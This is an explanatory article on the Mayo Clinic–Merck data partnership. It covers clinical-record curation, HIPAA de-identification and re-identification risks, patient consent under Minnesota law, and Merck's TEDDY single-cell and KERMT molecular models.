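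Converting records to a common format doesn't correct misleading ones. Doctors write notes to care for their patients and to get paid, and they rarely think about researchers who might read them later. A doctor may enter a code for Crohn's disease, a form of inflammatory bowel disease, when ordering a test that then rules it out. In a note, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A simple search for "multiple sclerosis" would also pick up "no sign of multiple sclerosis" and "mother had multiple sclerosis".

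It is also hard to tell which treatments patients actually took. A prescription shows that a doctor ordered a drug, but the patient may never have collected it or may have stopped after a week. *Auditable large language model curation of clinical notes refines glucagon-like peptide-1 initiation* used language models on nference's platform to identify more accurately, from clinical notes, when patients started certain diabetes and weight-loss drugs and whether they stayed on them. *Automated abstraction of clinical parameters of multiple myeloma from real-world clinical notes* used language models to extract details about a blood cancer.

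Language models can search far more notes than people could read, but they make mistakes. With 1.65 billion notes, a 1% error rate would affect more than 16 million of them. Researchers can estimate how often the model is wrong by comparing a sample of its answers with a doctor's, though this won't correct errors outside the sample.

Some information isn't in Mayo's records because many people travel there for specialist care and then go home, where another doctor may change their treatment. Healthcare Innovation reported that Mayo planned to introduce tokenization in 2026 to help fill these gaps. Tokenization software generally turns details such as a name and date of birth into a code. If two hospitals use the same method, a patient gets the same code at both, and researchers can link the records without seeing the name. Linking records would matter a great deal for diseases like multiple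 sclerosis that last for decades.

### A bowel disease project, step by step

Orchestrate can also add molecular measurements that hospital records often lack. Goyal gave MedCity News an example using inflammatory bowel disease. It is one of Merck's three diseases, but Goyal was describing the programme in general and didn't say that Merck was doing such a project. It would go as follows:

1. **Find a cohort.** The company looks through de-identified records for a suitable group of patients, such as people with Crohn's disease whose first drug stopped working.
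2. **Attach a specialist.** A Mayo expert in bowel disease joins the project and helps define the group. "Stopped working" isn't a box that doctors tick, so someone has to decide whether it means a change of drug, an operation or new ulcers on a colonoscopy.
3. **Obtain ethics approval.** An institutional review board, a committee that protects people who take part in research, reviews the plan. In the United States, studies that use only de-identified records often don't need this approval, but taking new samples from patients does.
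4. **Recruit patients.** Mayo asks people in the group to give more tissue. The company has seen only de-identified records, so Mayo presumably has to work out whom to contact.
5. **Profile the samples.** Mayo studies the patients' genes and proteins, examines the tissue for signs of disease, and measures epigenetic marks, which are chemical changes that help control which genes are active.
6. **Join the results to the record.** Mayo adds the measurements to each patient's de-identified history and lets the company study the two together.

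Goyal said Mayo would then give the company the data as "your playground" for finding targets. He also said that data never leave Mayo's control, so the company presumably works with them inside the closed workspace.

Tissue samples and medical histories are more useful together than alone. A tissue sample can show that a protein is abundant in an inflamed gut, and a medical history can show that a patient needed surgery. With both, researchers can check whether patients with more of the protein tend to have worse disease, although such a link wouldn't prove that the protein causes the damage.

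Timing is a more awkward problem, because tissue that Mayo collects in 2026 can't show what a patient's gut was like before an operation in 2019. Both the disease and its treatment may have changed the tissue since. The researchers could follow the patients for several more years to see who gets worse. They could also look in Mayo's biorepositories for samples from before the operation, though Mayo may not have kept the right tissue.

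## How well are patients' privacy and choices protected?

Mayo Clinic replaces the details that identify patients and keeps the records on computers it controls, so it would be hard, though not impossible, for someone at Merck to work out who a patient is. Patients have less say than they may realise. Mayo asks its Minnesota patients for permission to use their records in research but treats no reply as consent, and the leaflet it wrote for them in 2018 doesn't mention that drug companies may pay for access.

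### What US law requires

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, limits what American hospitals can do with health information that identifies a patient. Those limits no longer apply once a hospital has de-identified the data. HHS, the US government's health department, describes two ways to de-identify data.

One method, called Safe Harbor, is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The hospital can keep the year of a visit but not the day or month, and the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what is left. HHS gives the example of a woman who has an unusually large number of babies at once and appears in the news,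 because someone could identify her even with her name removed.

The other is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical training examines the data and concludes that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". The expert must document the analysis and the hospital must show it to HHS on request, but HIPAA doesn't require anyone to publish it. HHS sets no number for "very small". Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a threshold of 0.09, or about a one-in-eleven chance, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026).

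After either process, HIPAA allows the hospital to share or sell the data without asking patients or making the recipient promise not to identify anyone. HHS acknowledges that both processes leave some risk that patients could be identified.

Mayo uses expert determination. In *Accelerating AI innovation in healthcare*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote that an expert had found the Mayo Clinic Platform data they used to be de-identified under HIPAA, and that the terms of the expert's decision prevented them from sharing the raw data. The decision therefore seems to depend partly on the data staying where they are, and the same records might not count as de-identified if Mayo posted them online.

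### How Mayo disguises a record

Maneesh Goyal of Mayo Clinic Platform told MedCity News that removing identifiers isn't enough, because growing computing power makes it easier to work out who the patients are. Mayo changes the identifiers instead. Software from nference uses fixed rules and machine learning to find identifying details in doctors' notes, then replaces them with invented ones. If the software misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it apart from the invented names.

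Mayo also shifts all the dates in a patient's record by the same random amount. Goyal gave the example of a car accident that became public information. Someone who knew the date of the accident could look for a patient who arrived at the hospital that day, but the shifted date in the patient's record would no longer match.

Here is how the two approaches would change an invented patient's record if Mayo moved her dates back 11 days:

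| | Original record | After Safe Harbor | After Mayo's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Anna Berg | Removed | Julia Stone |
| First visit | 3 March 2025 | 2025 | 20 February 2025 |
| Second visit | 17 March 2025 | 2025 | 6 March 2025 |
| Time between visits | 14 days | Unclear from the dates | 14 days |

Researchers need that 14-day gap to tell, for instance, whether a patient's symptoms had improved two weeks after the first dose of a drug. But the gap could also help someone identify Berg. If a colleague knows that she went to hospital, returned 14 days later and had an operation 40 days after that, the colleague could look for a record with the same spacing, whatever dates it shows.

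Many patients would probably share the same two gaps between visits, but fewer would share a longer series. If every gap were equally likely to be any length from 1 to 60 days, there would be 3,600 possible pairs of gaps but almost 13 million possible series of four, which is more than the 7.3 million Mayo patients on the Platform. Real gaps vary less because doctors often ask people to come back after a round number of weeks or months, so singling someone out would take more visits. People with multiple sclerosis or bowel disease may have dozens of visits.

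The software also misses some identifiers. *Identifying the Best De-Identification Protocols*, by Halamka and Cerrato, reported that it found 99.4% of the identifiers in 10,000 Mayo notes. Halamka ran the Platform, and Cerrato worked for it. About 3% of what the software flagged wasn't identifying, so it also damages a little of the medical content.

Across all the notes on the Platform, that would leave about 10 million identifiers even if each note contained only one. Most, such as a common first name, would be of little use alone, but some could seriously compromise a patient's privacy. Halamka and Cerrato cite a phone number typed as "80055 51212", which a person might recognise and dial but software might overlook.

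The true miss rate could be higher, because researchers usually test such software against notes in which people have marked the identifiers, and people miss some too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes identifiers that both the software and the reference answers missed. It also warns that the name of a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child with cancer, even after the usual identifiers are removed.

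### How easily could someone identify a patient?

To identify a patient, someone needs a record that stands out, another source that includes the patient's name, and a way to match the two. HHS cites an estimate that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of Americans. Voter lists can connect those details to names. With only the year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code, the share falls to about 0.04%. Making a few details less precise therefore protects people very well when the data are a simple table.

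Doctors' notes are harder to protect. A note might mention that a patient runs a dairy farm, has twins and recently moved from Norway. None of this is on the Safe Harbor list, but a neighbour would recognise the patient. Jiang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Paradox of De-identification* (2026) that Safe Harbor was designed for tables and ignores such clues. Their team at New York University showed that AI could identify a patient from anonymised notes, according to Straight Arrow News' *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret*.

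The criticism was of Safe Harbor, which Mayo also considers inadequate. But the problem affects Mayo's method too, because Mayo keeps the notes for what they show about doctors' reasoning. If the farmer's name is replaced with an invented one, the notes still mention his farm, which could help someone identify him. In the past, that person would have had to read a huge number of notes to find him, but a language model can now do the reading.

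There is no standard way to measure the risk that patients will be re-identified, and the review *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* calls it challenging to quantify. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* points out that removing 99% of identifiers doesn't necessarily protect 99% of patients, because the risk also depends on how unusual the remaining text is.

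A hospital can test its own documents by simulating an attempt to identify the patients in them. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes a method in which a language model extracts clues from a case summary and ranks the people in a database who might fit. The method then produces a shortlist that contains the right patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the list has only three names, for example, the hospital can remove more detail or withhold the document.

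Some medical measurements can identify the person they came from. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) reported 85% accuracy in recognising 109 people from recordings of their heartbeats. This would be much harder with millions of patients, because the method also wrongly matched 15.6% of people unknown to the attacker. At that rate, searching a million strangers' recordings would produce 156,000 false matches. An attacker could shorten the list by also using age, sex and diagnosis.

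Heart recordings are among the data that companies may see. *Case-control study on post-COVID-19 conditions reveals severe acute infection*, which used nference's de-identified records of 6.9 million patients, lists heart recordings among the records' contents.

Images carry a similar risk. Neural networks can check whether two chest X-rays taken years apart show the same person, according to earlier research cited in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026). To identify a Mayo patient this way, someone would need another X-ray with the patient's name on it. Few people outside a hospital have one, although someone who had stolen images from a different hospital might.

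Genomic data are a central part of what Merck wanted from Mayo, and they are probably the most identifying data of all. Mayo can't replace a patient's genome with an invented one without making it useless for research, and the patient will have the same genome for life. Relatives share parts of it, so they can unintentionally reveal a person's identity. In 2018, California police identified the Golden State Killer, who had never uploaded his own DNA, by matching DNA from a crime scene to distant relatives' profiles on a genealogy site.

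### What the closed workspace can prevent

The closed workspace probably protects patients' privacy more than the invented names and dates do. A Merck scientist who wanted to compare Mayo's genomes with a genealogy site would need both in the same place, which the workspace makes difficult. Halamka and Cerrato justify the workspace as a way to stop people combining the records with outside data, and they acknowledge that people can sometimes identify patients from de-identified data that a hospital has released to the public. Mayo Clinic Platform's 2023 rules also forbade companies to try to identify anyone.

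It still can't stop a researcher from recognising someone. HHS gives the example of an employee who recognises a relative's record from a complicated series of surgeries. This could happen in Mayo's workspace if company staff can read individual records, and Mayo has given conflicting accounts of whether they can.

AI models could also carry patient information out of the workspace. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text, and memorise rare phrases much more often than common ones, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*. Patients with the most unusual histories are therefore the most exposed. A small model that only predicts whether someone will need surgery would pose less risk, because it can't write out sentences from a patient's notes. It is still unclear whether Merck can take models it has trained on Mayo's data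 out of the workspace.

Training a model across several hospitals creates another privacy risk, because each hospital sends out updates to the model. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* describes an attack that reconstructs the original text from such updates. When the model learned from only a few reports at a time, the attack recovered between 27% and 75% of sentences exactly. Training on more reports at a time generally makes the attack harder. The attacker would also need to see the updates, so in a network like Mayo's the most likely attacker would be someone with access to the central computer.

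A hacker with no connection to Merck would probably ignore the de-identified data and target Mayo's other copy, which includes patients' names. Merck's workspace does not protect that copy.

### What Mayo asks its patients

HIPAA doesn't require hospitals to get consent before sharing de-identified data. For example, the nference study *Weight-loss dynamics with tirzepatide versus semaglutide* didn't need patients' consent.

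Minnesota is stricter about medical records. A hospital there generally needs a patient's signed and dated consent to release their records, according to Health Information & the Law's *Privacy and Confidentiality in Minnesota*. But the state makes an exception for research, set out in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Disclosure of Health Records for External Research* (2023). For records from 1997 onwards, the hospital must tell current patients in writing that it may release their records and that they can object. It must also make reasonable efforts to get their written permission. If it mails the form twice and the patient doesn't object within 60 days of the second notice, it can treat the patient as having agreed.

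A 2014 letter from Mayo Clinic told patients that if they didn't return the form, "this will be considered approval". Mayo's 2018 leaflet says patients can refuse without any effect on their care and can change their minds at any time by writing to Mayo. They can also ask when Mayo released information from their record and how to contact the researcher who received it.

The leaflet says that Mayo sometimes shares information with approved outside research partners, but it doesn't say that these partners may be drug companies or that they may pay. Mayo Clinic's *Minnesota Research Authorization*, a web page for patients, says that only approved Mayo researchers have access to medical records for research. That is consistent with the Merck agreement only if "medical records" means records with the patient's real identity attached. Most patients probably wouldn't read the phrase that way.

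The Minnesota law may not cover Merck's access. It applies when a hospital releases health records to an external researcher. Mayo could argue that it releases nothing to Merck, because the records no longer identify anyone and never leave Mayo's control. A critic of the deal could reply that, for patients, letting a company study the records amounts to releasing them.

It is also unclear whether Mayo removes the records of people who said no before companies can use the data. In the post-COVID study, researchers using nference's de-identified records excluded patients who had no research authorization on file. Mayo therefore had some way to apply patients' choices to de-identified data, but it may either leave such patients out of the database or include them and rely on each research team to exclude them. Merck and Mayo didn't mention consent or opting out when they announced their agreement.

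Mayo also records the choices of some patients in other states. *Assessment of Clinician Diagnostic Concordance With Video Telemedicine* covered patients in Minnesota, Arizona, Florida, Iowa and Wisconsin, and left out those who had ticked a box against research when they registered. But a large share of the American patients on the Platform come from Mercy. Mayo's letters don't reach them, and HIPAA doesn't require Mercy to ask their permission.

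Opting out has limited effect once a company has trained a model on a patient's record. Mayo can stop using the record in new research, but it can't easily remove the record's influence from the model.

### Stored samples and new volunteers

Federal research rules treat old tissue samples much like old records. If researchers can't tell whom a sample came from, they generally don't need that person's consent. A hospital could let a company study tissue left over from an operation years ago, even if the patient never thought about research.

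Patients normally have to sign a consent form before giving a new sample for research. Under federal rules, the form should explain, where relevant, that someone may profit from the sample, whether the patient will get a share, and whether researchers may sequence the patient's whole genome. In a project on bowel disease, a patient who gives fresh tissue could therefore learn much more about the research than one who contributes only an old record, even though the same company studies both.

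Other samples come from volunteers who agreed to a broad range of future research. People who join the Mayo Clinic Biobank, for example, sign a consent form when they give blood. Merck and Mayo haven't said which of Mayo's collections Merck can use, so outsiders can't tell what the donors agreed to.

### Dinerstein v. Google

The best-known American lawsuit about this kind of deal involved Google and the University of Chicago. In 2017, they began developing software to predict events such as a patient's return to the hospital. The university gave Google de-identified records of every adult it had treated from January 2010 to June 2016, according to the trial court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*.

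Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital in June 2015, sued on behalf of its patients. He argued that the university hadn't de-identified the records properly. He also feared that Google could combine them with its other data to identify the patients. His claims included breach of contract, consumer fraud and intrusion on his privacy, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023).

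The trial court dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 11 July 2023 because Dinerstein lacked standing, the right to bring a case. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, he hadn't plausibly claimed that the deal had caused him a concrete injury or was about to. Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) called the ruling a major win for hospitals' privacy compliance officers.

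The defendants won because the appeals court decided that a patient can't sue in federal court over a mere possibility that someone will identify them. The court didn't rule that the deal was lawful or that the records were safe. A patient whom Google had identified would have a stronger case, but might never find out, because a company that has secretly identified someone has little reason to tell them.

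The ruling also has limited relevance to Merck. Minnesota is in a different federal appeals circuit, so courts there can consider the decision but don't have to follow it. Merck would also be harder to sue than Google in some respects. Google received its own copy of the Chicago records and already held a vast amount of information about many of the same people, while Merck has to use Mayo's workspace and probably knows much less about Mayo's patients from other sources.

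### Is it fair to sell access to patients' data?

Some people object to deals like this even if no patient is ever identified, because patients never agreed to them specifically. Someone might be happy for a Mayo doctor to study their record but not want a drug company to do so. Surveys in several countries have generally found that people trust companies with health data less than they trust doctors or universities. Mayo's form asks only about research in general, so a patient can't easily allow Mayo's doctors to use their record but refuse drug companies.

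A common argument against requiring hospitals to get every patient's explicit consent is that research would suffer. In a Mayo study of a sample of patients who visited Rochester between 1994 and 1996, only 3.2% refused to let Mayo use their records. But many others never answered, and if Mayo had counted silence as refusal, it would have lost 20.7% of the sample.

About 5.4% of patients under 60 refused, compared with 1.2% of older patients. People with a history of mental illness, infectious disease or reproductive problems were also more likely to refuse. If such patients are missing from the data, researchers may draw the wrong conclusions about a disease. This could matter to Merck because bowel disease and multiple sclerosis often begin in young adults.

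That is a good argument for an opt-out system, but it doesn't justify being vague about who gets the data. Mayo could tell patients plainly that drug companies pay to study de-identified records, and still treat those who don't respond as having agreed. More people might refuse than in the 1990s, when the question was about medical research in general and AI wasn't a consideration. If many did, that would suggest Mayo now gets permission partly by leaving this information off the form.

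People also object to private profit from patients' data. The most famous case is that of Henrietta Lacks. Doctors took her cancer cells without her consent in 1951, and companies have sold products based on them for decades. In 2023, her family settled a lawsuit against Thermo Fisher, which is now Mayo's partner in Precure. Merck could likewise earn billions from a drug that began with Mayo's records, while the patients get nothing.

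One record among millions adds very little to a discovery, though, so a fair payment to each patient might be a few dollars or less. A new drug would be worth far more to people with the disease. Mayo is also a nonprofit with no shareholders to pay, so it can spend Merck's fees on research or care. How much this helps patients depends on the size of the fees, which is undisclosed, and how Mayo uses them.

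The benefits may be unequal too. A new drug for multiple sclerosis could be too expensive for some of the patients whose records helped Merck develop it, especially those with poor insurance or at partner hospitals in poorer countries. That depends mostly on what Merck charges and what insurers cover. Mayo could in principle have negotiated for lower prices or wider access in return for its data, but neither side has said whether Mayo tried. A drug target that looks promising in Mayo's patients may also matter less in groups who rarely go there, though adding more hospitals would help with this.

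## What is a virtual cell, and what has Merck built?

A virtual cell is a computer model for predicting how a cell will change when someone switches off a gene or adds a drug. Merck wants to build such models but doesn't appear to have published one. Its best-documented model, TEDDY, mostly describes cells as they are. TEDDY is good at telling cell types apart and better than some other models at recognising disease, but Merck has published only one small test of whether it can predict the effect of a change.

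### Reading the RNA in a single cell

Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same 20,000 or so protein-coding genes. A nerve cell differs from a gut cell because different genes are active in each. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and usually makes a protein from the copy, so scientists can learn a lot about what a cell is doing by counting the RNA copies of each gene.

Older methods measured all the RNA in a piece of tissue together. Suppose a sample from an inflamed gut has twice as much RNA from one gene as a healthy sample. Every cell might have doubled its use of the gene, or a few immune cells that use it heavily might have moved in. A drug company would want to know which happened, because the answer affects which cells a drug should act on.

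Single-cell RNA sequencing can tell these possibilities apart. In the most common version, a machine separates the cells and attaches a different chemical tag to the RNA from each one. Scientists then sequence all the RNA together and use the tags to work out which cell each piece came from. This produces a huge table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene, and a count of RNA pieces in each box.

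Many of the counts are zero, partly because some genes are inactive and partly because the method misses a lot of RNA. *Better Models, Faster Training* (Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas et al., 2026) gives a range of 200 to 16,000 active genes per cell. RNA is also an imperfect guide to proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions. The review *Virtual cells* warns that RNA alone doesn't capture everything a cell is doing. According to *D2R2* (2026), most virtual cell research still relies on RNA because it is the most widely available measurement in large experiments on how cells respond to changes.

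### Describing a cell and predicting its response

Biologists have simulated cells for decades, mostly by writing equations for the reactions inside them. *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* (Bunne, Roohani and colleagues, 2024) dates the first whole-cell model to 2012. It simulated a bacterium with about 500 genes. A human cell has far more genes, and scientists don't know most of the equations.

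Bunne and colleagues proposed using neural networks to learn from data how cells behave. One network would turn the measurements of a cell into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cells. Other networks would use the embedding, for example to identify the cell's type or predict how a drug would change the embedding.

Researchers use "virtual cell" for models that do very different things. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* ranks these tasks by ambition, from filling in missing measurements, through predicting a cell's response to a change, to ranking drugs. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, define a predictive virtual cell more narrowly. Under their definition, the model must estimate a measurable response to a particular drug or genetic change in a particular kind of cell, and researchers must be able to check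 the estimate against data the model hasn't seen.

Drug discovery needs models that meet this narrower definition, because giving someone a drug is a deliberate change. Suppose two genes, A and B, are unusually active in diseased cells, and B's protein damages the tissue. At least three explanations would fit:

| What is happening in the cells | What scientists observe | What happens to B if they switch off A |
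|---|---|---|
| A activates B | Both genes are active | B becomes less active |
| B activates A | Both genes are active | B stays the same |
| A third gene activates both | Both genes are active | B stays the same |

A drug that blocks A would help only if A activates B. A model trained on untouched cells could learn that A and B go together and still be useless for choosing between them as targets. More data from untouched cells wouldn't necessarily help, but switching off A and measuring B would.

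Sequencing destroys the cell, so scientists can't measure the same cell before and after a change. They compare groups of cells instead. If gene B averages 10 RNA copies in untouched cells and 4 in cells where gene A is off, the estimated effect of turning A off is an average drop of 6 copies.

Scientists can't do every experiment, because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, and switching off each pair could have a different effect in each type of cell. A good virtual cell would let a company simulate most of these experiments on a computer and run only the promising ones in the laboratory. But independent tests have found that many current models predict such effects no better than very simple methods.

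### How Merck trained TEDDY

Merck built TEDDY with the consulting firm BCG. *TEDDY* (Chevalier, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes six main models with 70 million to 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The models are transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots. TEDDY learns which genes go together in cells, much as a chatbot's model learns which words go together in sentences.

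The training data came from CELLxGENE, a public collection of single-cell studies. When the team downloaded it in June 2024, it covered 24,000 donors and 122 diseases. The team removed cells that looked damaged or dying and kept 116 million, some of them from mice.

TEDDY was probably trained on fewer than 116 million distinct cells. Only 70 million of the cells in CELLxGENE came from datasets labeled as primary, so at least 46 million of TEDDY's cells must have come from other datasets. Most of the cells in those other datasets are likely to be repeats, because researchers often combine other people's data into new collections.

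There are two versions of TEDDY. The team used TEDDY-G for most of its tests because it did better than TEDDY-X. An invented cell with only five active genes shows how TEDDY-G works:

| Gene | RNA count in this cell | Typical count where the gene is active | Count divided by typical count | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNF | 1,000 | 250 | 4.0 | 1 |
| CD3E | 900 | 300 | 3.0 | 2 |
| IL7R | 600 | 300 | 2.0 | 3 |
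| GAPDH | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1.2 | 4 |
| ACTB | 4,500 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 5 |

The team scales each cell's counts to add up to 10,000 so that cells can be compared even if the machine captured more RNA from some than from others.

ACTB has the highest count, but nearly all cells use ACTB heavily to build their internal skeleton, so its count does little to distinguish this cell from others. The team therefore divides each count by the gene's typical count and ranks the genes by the result. TNF, which makes an inflammatory signal, moves from third place to first. TEDDY-G receives only the ranked list: TNF, CD3E, IL7R, GAPDH, ACTB.

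During training, the software hides 15% of the genes at random, or about one gene in a cell this small. If it hides CD3E, the model has to predict which gene belongs in second place. CD3E and IL7R are both typical of T cells, a type of immune cell, so a model that has learned which genes go together should give CD3E a fairly high probability.

The model also has to predict four annotations that the original researchers attached to the cell: the kind of disease, the tissue, the cell type and the donor's sex. The team grouped these annotations into 43 broad labels. The disease labels are categories such as "immune", "brain" and "healthy", rather than particular diseases such as multiple sclerosis.

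The software then measures how wrong the model was. The penalty for each prediction, called a loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The loss is zero if the model gave that answer a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. For the invented cell, the losses might be:

| What the model predicts | Right answer | Probability it gave that answer | Loss |
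|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gene | CD3E | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Disease | Immune | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Tissue | Digestive | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Cell type | Immune | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Sex | Female | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The gene-prediction loss is 1.39, and the four annotation losses add up to 1.71. TEDDY-G's training objective is to make the sum of the two as small as possible:

total loss = gene-prediction loss + annotation loss = 1.39 + 1.71 = 3.10

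The software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the total, then repeats this with more cells until it has used all 116 million once. It also varies how often the model has to predict each label, so that common labels don't dominate. Chevalier and colleagues found that models trained with the annotations were later better at recognising disease than models trained on genes alone.

TEDDY-X has a slightly different task. It is given the name of the hidden gene and predicts that gene's rank, from 1 for the highest to −1 for the lowest. For CD3E, the correct answer would be 0.5.

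Both versions can take in at most 2,048 genes per cell. Sadashivaiah and colleagues found that 43% of the cells in CELLxGENE have more active genes than that. For those cells, TEDDY-G presumably leaves out the lowest-ranked genes. These are often the least informative, but a gene can matter to a disease without being unusually active.

### How well does TEDDY recognise disease?

Chevalier and colleagues kept cells from 82 donors out of TEDDY's initial training. Some of these donors were healthy, and the others had one of 13 conditions, including multiple sclerosis. The team trained TEDDY further on labelled cells from 524 other donors, then had it predict the donor's condition from each of the 82 donors' cells. The largest TEDDY-G model was right for 72% of the cells. The best competing models, Nicheformer and scGPT, were both right for 64%, and Geneformer was right for 39%.

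Geneformer's 39% is probably close to what a model would get by giving every cell the most common label. It scored 0.22 on weighted F1, a measure that also penalises false alarms. A model that gave every cell the same label and was right 39% of the time would get the same score. TEDDY scored 0.68, so it had clearly learned something about the rarer conditions too. The team published no separate result for multiple sclerosis, so TEDDY could be much better or worse at recognising it than the 72% suggests.

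TEDDY did less well against its rivals on diseases that were absent from its initial training. The team removed all the data on five diseases, trained TEDDY on the rest, and then gave it labelled cells from some donors with each disease. It had to decide whether cells from other donors were healthy or diseased. Half were healthy, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. These are the shares of cells each method got right:

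| Disease | TEDDY-G, after further training | Nicheformer, after further training | Simple classifier using gene counts | Simple classifier using TEDDY-G's embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 94% ± 3 | 92% ± 4 | 90% ± 3 | 95% ± 2 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 75% ± 18 | 76% ± 16 | 64% ± 8 | 86% ± 7 |
| Stomach cancer | 56% ± 9 | 64% ± 11 | 49% ± 4 | 70% ± 9 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 56% ± 6 | 51% ± 1 | 47% ± 3 | 93% ± 10 |
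| Childhood Crohn's disease | 74% ± 18 | 71% ± 19 | 63% ± 20 | 72% ± 16 |

Chevalier and colleagues judged the difference between TEDDY and Nicheformer on these diseases to be within noise. The error ranges show how much the results varied across three ways of dividing the donors into training and test groups.

Childhood Crohn's disease is the most relevant of the five to the Mayo agreement. TEDDY's results for it range from 56%, barely better than guessing, to 92%. The data included 61,244 cells from only 16 donors, so each test group had five or six children, and one unusual child could change the result a lot. Sequencing more cells from the same children wouldn't help much, since cells from one child tend to resemble each other.

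The simple classifier did very well when it used TEDDY's embeddings, especially on rheumatoid arthritis, where TEDDY itself got only 56% after further training. A likely reason is that adjusting 400 million parameters on a few donors' cells made TEDDY learn those donors' peculiarities. The classifier has far fewer parameters, so it is less likely to learn them. If that is the reason, Merck might get more from TEDDY by keeping its parameters fixed and training small models on its embeddings.

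Two problems affect all these results. Nobody knows which cells are diseased, so the team counted every cell from a sick donor as diseased, though many may be normal. A perfect score may therefore be impossible. Laboratories also handle samples differently. If most samples of one disease came from the same laboratory, a model could learn to recognise the laboratory rather than the disease. Chevalier and colleagues acknowledge that such differences between laboratories may have affected the tests on absent diseases.

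The team also tried TEDDY on 536,207 gut cells from people with Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis or neither, this time without further training. If TEDDY's embeddings are good, cells of the same type should form clusters. On a combined measure of how well the clusters matched experts' labels, TEDDY scored 0.72 for broad cell types and 0.76 for finer ones, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for Cell2Sentence, a model of similar size. TEDDY also separated CD4 and CD8 T cells, two closely related kinds of immune cell that Cell2Sentence mixed up. This could help Merck identify which cells behave differently in bowel disease, although the team didn't test here whether TEDDY can tell sick people from healthy ones.

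### A simulated knockout of one gene

Merck's team came closest to testing TEDDY as a virtual cell in a simulated experiment on GATA4, a gene that helps control other genes in the heart. GATA4's protein switches some of these genes, its direct targets, on or off itself. Others, its indirect targets, respond to changes in the direct ones. Housekeeping genes, which nearly all cells need, should hardly respond.

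The team took data from 236 fetal heart muscle cells in which GATA4 was active. For each cell, TEDDY produced an embedding for every active gene. The team then set GATA4's activity to zero in the data, ran TEDDY again, and measured how much each gene's embedding changed.

On average, the direct targets changed most, the indirect targets less and the housekeeping genes least, as biologists would expect. Geneformer separated the targets from the housekeeping genes but not the direct targets from the indirect ones, and scGPT showed no clear difference between any of the groups. The team hadn't trained TEDDY for this task, so the result is a promising sign that a model can learn something about causes from untouched cells.

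This result is still far from what a drug company needs. The pattern was consistent across the 236 cells and very unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁰ or smaller, but researchers can't tell from a change in an embedding whether a gene would become more or less active, or by how much. The team also tested only one gene, whose role was already well known, in one kind of cell. Chevalier and colleagues list predicting the effects of perturbations as future work and suggest adding data from large perturbation experiments to the training.

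Iya Khalil, who heads data, AI and genome sciences at Merck, made a stronger claim when Raley (2025) interviewed her for *Progressing Precision Medicine Discovery With AI*. She said TEDDY had allowed Merck to "distinguish causal regulatory signals from downstream effects." The GATA4 test supports this claim for a single gene. Merck may have done more tests privately, but the published evidence doesn't justify such a general statement.

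### Merck's single-cell models of 2026

In April 2026, Sadashivaiah and colleagues at Merck described four newer models, which they trained on 131.6 million cells from CELLxGENE. Each has 160 million parameters, fewer than the largest TEDDY. Two of them can take in about 4,000 genes per cell, twice TEDDY's limit. These two predicted hidden genes better than the 2,000-gene models on all six test datasets, including one from the colon.

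The team's main change was to replace the transformer's usual softmax attention with sigmoid attention. Attention determines how much each gene influences the model's representation of another. In softmax attention, the weights add up to 1, so two genes that both strongly control a third have to share the total and might get 0.5 each. Sigmoid attention sets each weight separately, so both could get 0.9. This fits biology better, because several genes often control another at the same time.

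The sigmoid models predicted hidden genes better than the softmax models and trained up to 10% faster. In a dataset of heart cells, the sigmoid model also separated cell types 25% more clearly. But Sadashivaiah and colleagues tested only how well the models describe cells, not whether they can predict the effect of switching off a gene, so the newer models, like TEDDY, haven't been shown to work as virtual cells.

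Merck may have better models that it has not released. In September 2026, Merck's page on Hugging Face, a site where companies share AI models, listed TEDDY as its only single-cell model, with no update for a year. An agreement that Buntz dates to August 2025 also gave Merck access to simulated cancer cells from Turbine. Merck wants to use them to find weaknesses in tumours that resist treatment. Turbine owns the technology, and Merck's access would have ended after a year, around August 2026, unless Merck extended it.

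### KERMT predicts how molecules behave

TEDDY could help Merck choose a target. Once chemists have a target, KERMT, the model that Merck developed with Nvidia, helps them find a small molecule that would make a good drug.

KERMT represents a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds. Merck and Nvidia trained it on the structures of 11 million compounds, then on laboratory measurements (Adrian, Chung and colleagues, 2025, *Multitask finetuning and acceleration of chemical pretrained models*). The model predicts properties such as how well the body absorbs a molecule, how quickly the body gets rid of it and whether it is toxic. A chemist could use it to rank a thousand possible molecules and make only the top few.

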